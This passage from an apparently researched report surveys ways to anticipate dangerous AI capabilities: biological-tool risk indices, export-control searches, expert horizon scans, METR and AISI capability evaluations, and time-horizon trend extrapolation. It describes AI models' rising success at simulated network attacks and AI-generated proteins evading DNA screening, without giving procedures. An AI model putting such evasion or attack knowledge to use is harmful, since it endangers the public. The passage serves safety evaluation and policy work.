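The team shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 to assess, seeking a mix of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. They rated each tool on those abilities, its maturity and its availability, then combined the ratings into a single score. A tool's score could therefore rise without any scientific advance, for instance if its developer put the code online.

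RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, which means each needs its own follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the red tools can do things like predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the red tools are open source. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the index doesn't name the tools it scored.

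Red tools make up 23% of the 57 scored, but that figure can't be applied to the 1,074 tools the team left out. The team picked the 57 partly because those tools looked advanced, and Halstead expects most biological tools to pose little risk.

The index catalogues published capabilities and doesn't forecast new ones. Neither RAND nor Zakaria reports comparing the ratings with tests of the tools, so it's unknown how many of the 13 are false alarms. It's also unknown how many of the tools the team never scored are dangerous. Unpublished checks may exist, since Halstead expects much of the work on these risks to stay unpublished or heavily redacted. Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools, but for tools that design pathogens, this brings back the danger that first led people to read the literature. The index can still narrow the tools to consider testing from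 over a thousand to a few dozen.

Zakaria also gives two examples of recent leaps in capability. One is the same work on AI-written virus genomes. The other is Microsoft researchers' finding that AI-generated protein sequences could pass the screening software DNA companies use while keeping the harmful structure. This finding led to better detection methods, which shows that publicly reporting a danger can produce a defence. It also weakens the case for relying on DNA screening as the fallback once a tool has been released.

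An index like this goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. Zakaria also warns that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries, for example when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI system that can plan and repeat experiments. RAND describes the existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive".

RAND's answer is the Risk Index Observatory, which it plans to update continuously. A program would search the web for new biological tools in near real time. A language model specialised for the field would then read their technical descriptions, make a first estimate of their risk and prioritise them for expert review. The public would get summaries, while trusted government users would get detailed assessments and early alerts. RAND also plans a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from the characteristics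 and release plans its developer enters.

This plan comes closest, of all the systems here, to an automated hazard monitor, but most of it doesn't seem to be running yet. RAND's project page, dated June 1, 2026, describes the observatory as under development, with automated searches to come "eventually". A web search in early December 2026 found no sign of a launch.

There are therefore no accuracy figures to report, and the language model's part in the plan deserves some caution, because GPT-4.1 was unreliable when Sharma and colleagues used it to score preprints. Experts reviewing RAND's alerts could catch false alarms, but they would be less likely to notice a dangerous tool that the model had ranked at the bottom. Even if everything works, the observatory would mainly find tools after their developers had described them. It would shorten the delay between publication and assessment, which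 can now be a year or more.

A much larger system is already in use for a different purpose. The European Union restricts exports of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, and sharing technical knowledge abroad can count as an export. In 2020, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the University of Liège built TIM Dual-Use to find publications that might contain such knowledge. *The TIM Dual-use dashboard* (Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system searches more than 102 million documents dating back to 1996. These include abstracts of scientific publications, patents from more than 90 authorities, and descriptions of EU-funded research projects.

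The system uses more than 380 keyword search queries. Most correspond to items on the EU's export-control list, which ranges from nuclear materials to aerospace. Others cover emerging technologies, such as AI and biotechnology, that are mostly not on the list. Each query combines search terms with the operators AND, OR and NOT, and specifies which parts of a document to search.

Suppose a query for jet-engine parts requires both "turbine blade" and "cooling". It will find an abstract that contains both terms, but not one that calls the same part a "film-cooled aerofoil". It will also miss a document with one term only in the title and the other only in the abstract, unless the query combines the two fields. Adding synonyms finds more documents but also brings in more irrelevant ones. For emerging technologies, the builders chose broad queries because nobody yet knows all the possible uses.

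Embeddings would help with differences in wording, but they wouldn't solve the main problem that Sevini and colleagues describe. A material or machine often falls under export control because of a specific figure, such as its tensile strength. Titles and abstracts rarely give such figures, and no method can recover a figure that the text omits. The builders therefore say that a technical expert must always assess the results. A hazard monitor that reads only abstracts would have the same problem if the danger of a new AI system depended on a figure such as its success rate.

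In 2021, researchers from Liège and King's College London reviewed the queries. They judged whether the results were relevant and complete, then added and removed keywords and merged some queries, which left 384. The account of this review gives no figures for precision or recall. Recall would be especially hard to measure because it requires knowing how many of the 102 million documents are relevant.

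TIM Dual-Use is also too slow for early warning about AI. Sevini and colleagues say the database gets new documents every six months, while the Joint Research Centre says on its public page that updates are annual. The scientific documents in the database are journal articles, conference papers, reviews and book chapters, not preprints. These delays matter less for its intended users, such as a university checking which of its past publications might have needed an export licence.

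Like the Global Risk Index, TIM Dual-Use is a catalogue. Users can read its charts of publications per year as a kind of forecast. The chart for quantum computers, for example, rises almost exponentially, but users can't tell from it when a quantum computer will be able to do a particular task. The system does show that a public body can keep hundreds of searches running for years over a very large collection of papers and patents.

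### Forecasts by experts and by machine

NTI's horizon scans do try to look ahead. Teran prepared the first, published in March 2026, from existing studies and from interviews and other exchanges with 21 experts in late 2025. In the next 6 to 18 months, the scan forecasts a second generation of protein and genome models whose designs need less laboratory testing, as well as "closed-loop" systems that make, test and refine designs automatically. In two to five years, it forecasts that language models will run biological workflows at least as well as human experts.

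Unlike the catalogues, these forecasts name new capabilities and give rough dates. Experts made them using their own judgement, informed by reading, without a program to match texts. The experts also disagreed on basic questions, such as whether genome models like Evo were revolutionary or underwhelming.

The second scan, from May 2026, says that developments have continued "largely as expected", but it doesn't score the earlier forecasts. Scoring them would be difficult because they don't include probabilities or define what counts as correct. For example, the forecast about closed-loop systems could be judged either as already correct or as not yet settled. NTI reports that GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a closed loop with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. It also reports the experts' view that automated laboratories can handle particular workflows but not the range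 of work that a human researcher does.

The dates are also imprecise. The second scan estimates that systems that also retrain their own models in a continuous cycle are two to five years away, but in a summary of the same scan, Teran expects closed-loop systems with compounding gains "in the coming months". It is too early for a full verdict because the shorter of the first scan's two forecast periods doesn't end until 2027.

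The second scan also shows how quickly a forecast can need updating. NTI finished its interviews at the beginning of April 2026, and the experts described a period of refinement without fundamental shifts. Later that month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and NTI added a supplement on "step-changes" in what frontier models could do. The largest jump was in cybersecurity, which NTI had not set out to forecast. But both models also improved at biology, and Mythos solved 30% of the bioinformatics test problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve. NTI warns that a similar jump could happen in biological reasoning. It plans a scan every six months, so such a jump could easily fall between two scans.

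US security agencies have tried to automate forecasting from publications. FUSE, an intelligence programme of the 2010s, searched papers and patents for emerging technologies and measured how accurate its forecasts were. A later project, funded by the US government's nuclear nonproliferation research office, studied the researchers themselves. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities using Dynamic Graph Transformers* (Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict what scientists in AI and nuclear science would do next.

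Researchers turned tens of thousands of papers into a network of dated links between scientists and their co-authors, institutions and topics. They trained a neural network on the links up to 2018 or 2019, then tested it on predicting links from 2020 and 2021, such as who a given author's next co-author would be.

For each real link, the researchers mixed the right answer with 200 random alternatives and had the model rank all 201. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer. If the right answers came first, second and tenth in three trials, the score would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.53. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.03. These were the main results:

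| What the model predicted | AI | Nuclear science |
|---|---:|---:|
| Who a scientist would work with | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Which institution a scientist would work with | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Links between scientists and topics | 0.53 | 0.22 |

All of these are far better than chance. The model also did 30% to 80% better than the best methods that ignore time. But random alternatives make the test easy, since most of them would be implausible. An analyst would have to choose among many plausible candidates, such as colleagues who work on the same subject.

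The stability of the nuclear field also raised its scores. Established authors accounted for 99% of the collaborations, and most of these repeated earlier ones. In one of the two nuclear collections, the researchers kept only authors with at least 20 papers, which cut the number of papers from 531,000 to 48,000. That filter would remove most newcomers, including anyone at the start of a new weapons effort. Collaborations involving China were the hardest to predict in nuclear science, although China appeared in the data more than any other country.

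This study made real forecasts and measured their accuracy, but it forecast research activity rather than capabilities themselves. Its "capabilities" are keywords from fixed lists, 20 for AI and 51 for nuclear science. The model could predict that someone would publish on reinforcement learning, but not that an AI system would be able to do something new. It also couldn't flag a topic missing from its lists.

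The researchers point out that their models used earlier data to predict the popularity of language modelling in 2020, which would have been a valuable forecast given what language models went on to do. However, experts had chosen the AI keywords partly by how often each appeared in a collection of papers that ran to 2021. The experts included "language model" because they already knew it mattered.

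## The case for testing models instead

The main alternative to reading about AI systems is to test them. A capability evaluation gives a model a task and records whether it succeeds, so evaluators don't have to infer the ability from an abstract. Supporters of testing can also argue that the papers behind general-purpose models rarely mention anything dangerous, and that developers keep some of their most important results private.

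### Dangerous skills from general training

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Most earlier translation systems processed a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer relates every word directly to every other word, so a computer can work on the whole sentence at once, which makes training faster. The largest model in the paper took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips.

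The abstract of "Attention Is All You Need" presents "a new simple network architecture, the Transformer, based solely on attention mechanisms". It gives results for translating English into German and French, and for parsing, which means working out the grammar of a sentence. The abstract shares only words like "and" and "in" with a harmless task such as "find and correct errors in a computer program", so Webb's word pairs would produce no match. The paper's title doesn't name a task at all. Embeddings might do slightly better because both texts concern computing, but many other papers on neural networks would probably be just as close to the task. In a list of job tasks, the best match for the abstract would probably be something a translator does.

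Language models built on the Transformer now write software and exploit security flaws. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the design, hints at such uses only once in its abstract, which states that the Transformer "generalizes well to other tasks" but gives only parsing sentences as an example.

This example was chosen with hindsight, and no sensible monitor would rely on a single paper. Researchers later published many papers on language models that write code, and those would closely match a programming task. But by the time a paper reports that a model can write code, the capability usually already exists. A forecaster needs an earlier paper that names the task, and there may not be one for an ability that comes from general training.

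Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has more direct evidence of how such abilities arise. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this additional training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is adjusted to favour whatever scores well.

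To limit misuse of the open release, Moonshot removed both kinds of material from the training data and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It compared versions trained with and without the cuts on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choice. The version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

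The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the gain over K3 despite losing the training material most obviously related to hacking. Moonshot attributes the model's overall improvement to "large-scale joint RL [reinforcement learning] across hundreds of downstream domains", a phrase that wouldn't match any step of an attack. The company could warn about the model's hacking ability because it had measured that ability.

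The experiment doesn't show that general training alone produced the ability. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so the security material mattered. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but the security exercises make that only partly true. The model also retains whatever it learned from K3's original training, where Moonshot describes no cuts, and a filter may miss relevant material. Writing an exploit is largely programming, so practice at programming should help with it but may help much less with growing a virus. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the version that Moonshot held back.

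### What developers keep private

In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published account. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A hazard monitor would want much of the same information, since anything that helps a rival catch up may also indicate what models will soon be able to do.

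METR could still publish its main conclusions, which surprised people who follow AI closely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. (Halstead here is Brendan Halstead, not the author of the GovAI study.) METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

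Lifland and colleagues responded by bringing forward their forecast for an AI researcher so capable that a company would choose it over the best human team. All of them now expect this in 2027. The one who had expected it soonest had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized".

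These forecasters were already following the public evidence, and they changed their minds within a week of METR's publication. That suggests the public evidence was out of date. But their forecasts concern AI research in general, not a particular dangerous ability, and METR had significant doubts about how to interpret its results.

Developers also have stronger models than those they release, such as Moonshot's version without the cuts. Even a model the public has heard of can change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview after publishing its first results. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A monitor that looked only for new papers or product names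 could easily miss an improvement like this.

These cases show that developers keep important evidence private, but not how much of their research goes unpublished. To estimate that, someone would need to count each company's papers and patents, compare them with the research it had done, and measure how long it waited to publish.

Secrecy also makes testing harder. METR could examine Anthropic's work only because Anthropic agreed. METR's regular measurements cover public models, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The measurements may appear some time after a model's release, and METR skips some models. An outsider without access can't test an internal model, just as they can't read an unpublished paper. Secrecy therefore gives only the developer, and the organisations it lets in, a reason to prefer testing.

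### How testers measure an ability

Many evaluations compare AI with people by measuring how long tasks take. AISI has a collection of self-contained hacking tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in websites and programs. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model then attempts the tasks, and the testers calculate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given probability of success.

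METR finds the time horizon by fitting a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for short tasks to near 0 for long ones. One way to write such a curve is:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The 50% time horizon is $h$, and $b$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 60 and $b$ is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 20% for a four-hour task and 80% for a 15-minute task. Its time horizon could be reported as an hour or as 15 minutes, depending on the success rate chosen.

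AISI mostly reports the 80% horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's collection. This is much easier to interpret than a text similarity of 0.79, which doesn't measure how often a system would succeed.

AISI also runs longer tests on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One has 32 steps, and the model starts with access to the network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts, and the newer version of Mythos Preview in six. These tests address a problem with exposure scores, which can be high even if AI would fail at an essential step. A model that completes a cyber range has managed every step in order. However, the networks are small and undefended, so success doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

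CSIS recommends that evaluators also report what human help and physical materials a person would still need, and whether the same ability would help defenders.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because different prompts, better tools or more time might have led to success. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. With this limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at five of the six tasks that AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

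Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this problem mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. They also assume that tests never credit a model with more than it can do, so the estimate is a lower bound. If a model's true level $y$ is above a threshold $y^*$, the probability that the tests reveal this is:

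$$P=1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The function $r(u)$ is the tests' sensitivity at danger level $u$. If it were 0.5 at every level, the tests would have a 39% chance of revealing a model one unit above the threshold and a 63% chance of revealing a model two units above it. If the sensitivity were 2, the chance at one unit would be 86%. If no test covered the first unit above the threshold, the tests would have no chance of revealing a model within that unit.

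These numbers are invented, and the sensitivity of real tests would be hard to estimate. But the formula shows why testers need some tasks well beyond what current models can do. If they write harder tests only after models pass the old ones, they may discover a dangerous ability late. Bova and colleagues warn that competition between developers can make this worse by discouraging investment in testing or preventing anyone from acting on the results.

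### Extending the trend

An evaluation needs a model that already exists. To forecast what later models will do, testers measure successive models and extend the trend. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, then a horizon of $H_0$ today becomes this after $m$ months:

$$H(m)=H_0\times 2^{m/d}$$

METR's first paper on this method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, then among the best models, at around 110 minutes. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal reports that the doubling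 time is now roughly 3.6 months.

At that rate, task length would grow about tenfold in a year and 32-fold in 18 months, which is how long most patent applications stay unpublished after the first filing.

AISI's measurements of hacking ability show how much a forecast would depend on the estimated doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, while AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Reaching that length would require about five and a half doublings, which would take 44 months at the first rate and 26 at the second. But by May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had substantially exceeded both trends and were succeeding at AISI's longest tasks almost every time.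 AISI couldn't tell whether progress had permanently accelerated, and its tasks were too short to show how far the models' abilities extended.

The estimates also rest on little data. Only six tasks in the collection take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so at least the earlier trend doesn't depend on a single result. AISI says the curve is not a prediction or a fixed law.

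Forecasters have sometimes expected progress to be faster than it was. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported that there had been reasonably strong arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks by then, but that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since METR's latest doubling time still implied tenfold growth.

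Successive doublings of an AI's time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, length has little effect on how hard a task is for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as equally difficult could get the date of a capability badly wrong.

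Results also depend on the kind of task. Tests are easiest to run on tasks that a computer can check, such as getting a program to work correctly. METR's latest update includes tasks that require more judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

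*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam finds that time horizons at 80% success, when estimated from METR's measurements, are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam derived the METR figures from models' scores on a broader capability index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the comparison weakens the claim that evaluations always give a lower bound on capability. A test may understate what a model could do with more tokens while overstating how well it would perform on messier work outside the test.

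Even so, trend extrapolation produces dated, numerical forecasts that people can check, which the literature-based systems described earlier mostly do not. Within months of AISI's February estimate, for example, two new models had substantially exceeded the trend.

### How expert forecasts fared

Experts have also tried to predict hazardous capabilities using their own judgement. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records.

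In one question, the institute asked when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory experiments with viruses. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, to measure how well teams of virologists did, and found that OpenAI's o3 could match a top-performing team by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

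The typical forecast was therefore more than five years too late, since the model matched the best virology team within months of the survey. The error mattered because the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI had this ability.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked people to predict the results of the 153-person trial mentioned earlier. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial. Novices had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless kind of virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025.

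The 77 forecasters included 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, as well as biosecurity experts and virologists. These were their median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
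| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate predictions. There were only 17 of them, so this might not hold in a larger group. After learning the results, forecasters expected the success rate with language models to be only 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Those predictions can't be checked yet because no result is available.

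Together, the studies suggest that experts can underestimate what AI can do on a written test and overestimate how much it helps people in a laboratory. Running the tests exposed both errors. But these are only two forecasts, and nobody has tried a text-based method on the same questions, so the studies don't show that reading the literature would have produced worse answers.

### Tools that testers never see

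Testing the leading models can also give warning about models that testers haven't seen. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the most advanced ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. If a test finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders may have several months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. Like the interval between AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, this lag gives notice that a capability will spread, but no warning before it first appears.

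That warning depends on the leading developers reaching the ability first. It may fail for specialised tools, which can come from research groups unconnected to those developers. For example, the researchers who designed new bacteriophage genomes used language models trained on genetic sequences and adapted for the work. CSIS notes that they also needed expert knowledge, software to filter the designs, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Testing a chatbot wouldn't have revealed what this combination could do.

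Evaluators can test a tool only if they know it exists, and the Global Risk Index found most of its tools by searching the literature.

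## Whether exposure scores measure what AI can do

A system that monitors papers and patents would base its alarms on exposure scores, so it would work only if AI can do the high-scoring tasks or soon will. Economists have rarely checked this directly. They have compared exposure scores with employment, wages, unemployment claims, records of what people use AI for, and other exposure scores.

### Robots and software

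To check the method on robots and software, Webb compared occupations at the 25th percentile of exposure, which are more exposed than a quarter of all occupations, with occupations at the 75th. Septiandri and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1980 to 2010 with their own measure. They kept Webb's controls for industry, education, the general polarisation of wages, and how easily employers could move the work abroad. Higher exposure went with these changes:

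| | Word pairs (Webb) | Whole-text embeddings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robots: employment | −9% to −18% | −9% |
| Robots: wages | −8% to −14% | −4% |
| Software: employment | −7% to −11% | −10% |
| Software: wages | −2% to −6% | −7% |

Septiandri and colleagues think the falls Webb estimates are too large because word pairs sometimes link a task to an unrelated patent. That would explain the results for robots but not those for software, where Septiandri and colleagues estimate a bigger fall in wages than any Webb does.

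Two different ways of comparing the text of robot and software patents with other texts both picked out occupations that later shrank. This agreement on direction is encouraging because the patents don't list the jobs that will shrink. But both tests use the same two technologies and the same kind of regression, so a flaw in either would affect both results.

### Patents since 1850

Liu and colleagues tested their scores over a much longer period, from 1850 to 2010, by checking whether occupations whose tasks resembled one period's patents later lost employment. A simple comparison could mislead because inventors respond to the labour market. If workers are already leaving an occupation, firms have a reason to pay for machines that do its work, and the occupation might have shrunk without the machines.

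Patents may be a response to wages, which makes it hard to tell whether they caused a change in jobs. Liu and colleagues therefore used the part of patenting that they could predict from breakthroughs in other fields. For example, breakthroughs in information storage led to new computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and breakthroughs in railways led to new patents for vehicles in general around 1900. A better storage disk probably wasn't a response to bookkeepers' wages. So if bookkeepers lost work after the computing patents that followed, the patents are a more plausible cause. This assumes that the storage breakthroughs affected bookkeepers' jobs only through those patents.

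Occupations with higher average exposure had weaker employment growth afterwards. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those with exposure concentrated in a few tasks did better. For example, automatic telephone exchanges displaced operators, whereas software for filing expenses relieves an academic economist of one task. The pattern held in most periods and within single industries. The exception was 1880 to 1920, when occupations were changing in ways that the census categories don't capture.

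The results also differed by type of task. Employment fell in every period in occupations whose manual tasks were similar to patents. Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no consistent link with employment. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment before the computer revolution and falling employment after the 1960s. Liu and colleagues infer that earlier inventions helped people with cognitive work, while more recent ones have replaced those workers.

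A close match suggests that an invention is related to a task, but doesn't show whether it does the task or helps a person do it. This ambiguity matters more to an economist than to a hazard monitor, because a tool that makes an attacker much more effective is dangerous even if it can't act alone. The monitor still needs to know how much the tool helps, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

### Why jobs are an indirect test

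Webb does not claim that robots or software caused the falls in employment and wages. Even a proven effect on jobs would be indirect evidence of what a technology can do, because an AI system's abilities change employment only after someone turns them into a product, sells it for less than a worker costs, and persuades employers to use it.

Demand also affects how many hours people work. Suppose AI lets an analyst write a report in half the time. If customers want as many reports as before, the working hours fall by half. If a lower price doubles the number of reports they buy, the hours stay the same, and if it triples the number, the hours rise by half. The AI's ability is identical in all three cases. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* discusses this as an example of Jevons paradox, the observation from 1865 that people may use more of a resource once they can use it more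 efficiently.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise exposure measures for assessing only whether automation is feasible, and not the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast employers adopt it. Their review covers research that found US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, and research that found effects smaller than 1% in Denmark, where employers could buy the same chatbots.

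Economic conditions can also make a score look accurate for reasons unrelated to AI. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, combined the language-model exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues with monthly US unemployment claims. Workers in exposed fields such as computing usually have a lower risk of unemployment than workers in less exposed fields such as construction, but this advantage shrank sharply from early 2022. A simple comparison of the periods before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would show a large and highly significant effect of exposure, even though the change began months before the launch.

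But the change began months before the launch and followed interest rates, which the US central bank had started raising that spring. When Frank and colleagues allowed interest rates to affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently, exposure after the launch explained less than 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in unemployment risk, and its effect was no longer significant. The same early rise appeared with other exposure scores, including one based on actual use of Claude. The researchers acknowledge that unemployment risk in computing did rise after the launch in a few states, such as California and Washington, so AI may have played some part there.

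Remote work creates a similar problem. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* cites a study that found a correlation of 0.7 between whether people can do a job remotely and whether generative AI can do it, so a fall in hiring for remote jobs could easily look like an effect of AI.

Evidence from the British government is more favourable to the scores. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* measured the exposure of 949 combinations of department, profession and grade before ChatGPT's launch, then followed their job adverts until March 2026. In the first year, exposure was only weakly linked to recruitment. In the second, exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with about 10% fewer advertised posts in a typical group. The researchers found no single month when recruitment suddenly changed, and they don't claim that AI caused the fall.

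A hazard monitor can't use employment data to establish or rule out that an exposure score measures AI capability. A score could predict job losses without measuring capability, because it happens to pick out office jobs that suffer when interest rates rise. It could also fail to predict job losses despite measuring capability well, if employers haven't adopted the technology.

### How Webb's scores compare with others

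Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested Webb's scores against rival measures on the same outcome. They used unemployment claims from every US state from 2010 to 2020. For each broad group of occupations, in each state and month, they calculated:

$$\text{unemployment risk}=\frac{\text{people claiming benefits}}{\text{people claiming benefits}+\text{people employed}}$$

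If 50 former construction workers are claiming benefits in a state where 950 people work in construction, the risk is 5%.

They then calculated how much of the variation in this risk each score explained. The best score on its own, a 2016 estimate of automation risk, explained 10.7%, and Frey and Osborne's well-known 2013 estimate explained 0.1%. Together, the scores explained 29.8%. Adding them to a model that already included skills, education, state, year and season raised the share explained from 57.4% to 75.5%.

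The combined model gives each score a weight, which is zero if the score adds nothing to the others. Webb's three scores come from one formula applied to different patents, but their weights differed widely. The robot score had the largest positive weight in the full model, at 0.52. The AI score's weight was only 0.06 in the full model and zero in the version without the other controls. The software score's weight was zero in both versions, even though software is one of the two technologies Webb used to validate the method.

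That is a poor result for the software score, but it doesn't prove the score is useless. A score can get zero weight because another one already carries the same information. The data are also coarse, since all computing and mathematical jobs in a state count as one group. The AI score had a limited chance to succeed in a decade that ended before today's large language models existed.

Webb's AI score did better in a study of job adverts from 2010 to 2018. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, that study measured firms' exposure in three ways, one of which used Webb's score. Highly exposed firms advertised more AI jobs and fewer other jobs. The extra AI jobs suggest that the firms had found uses for AI, which a fall in employment alone would not.

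Frank, Ahn and Moro also checked how well the scores agreed. For a typical pair, one score explained 6.8% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.26. Some pairs ranked occupations in roughly opposite orders. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the scores cover different things, from routine manual work to language models. The closest match was between Webb's AI and software scores, each of which explained 49% of the variation in the other. These should overlap because AI is a kind of software, but the method may add to the resemblance if a task described in technical language tends to match patents of any kind.

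The scores of Eloundou and colleagues measure exposure to language models, yet they have a negative weight in a model of unemployment through 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Language models can hardly have caused that, so the scores must reflect something else about the jobs, such as how much of the work takes place at a desk. Frank, Ahn and Moro interpret the improvement of 18 percentage points as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but some of the improvement probably comes from features of the jobs that their controls missed.

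### What people use Claude for

Records of AI use are a closer test of capability, because people are unlikely to keep using AI for a task if it never helps. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi) compared its ratings from seven models with Anthropic's records of which tasks people do with Claude. Anthropic's measure for a task $t$ has three parts:

$$u_t=\mathbf{1}\{\text{at least 100 recorded uses}\}\times\mathbf{1}\{\beta_t\ge 0.5\}\times a_t$$

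The first part is 1 if Anthropic recorded at least 100 uses, and 0 otherwise. The last part, $a_t$, runs from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. Only 7.6% of the tasks have a value above zero.

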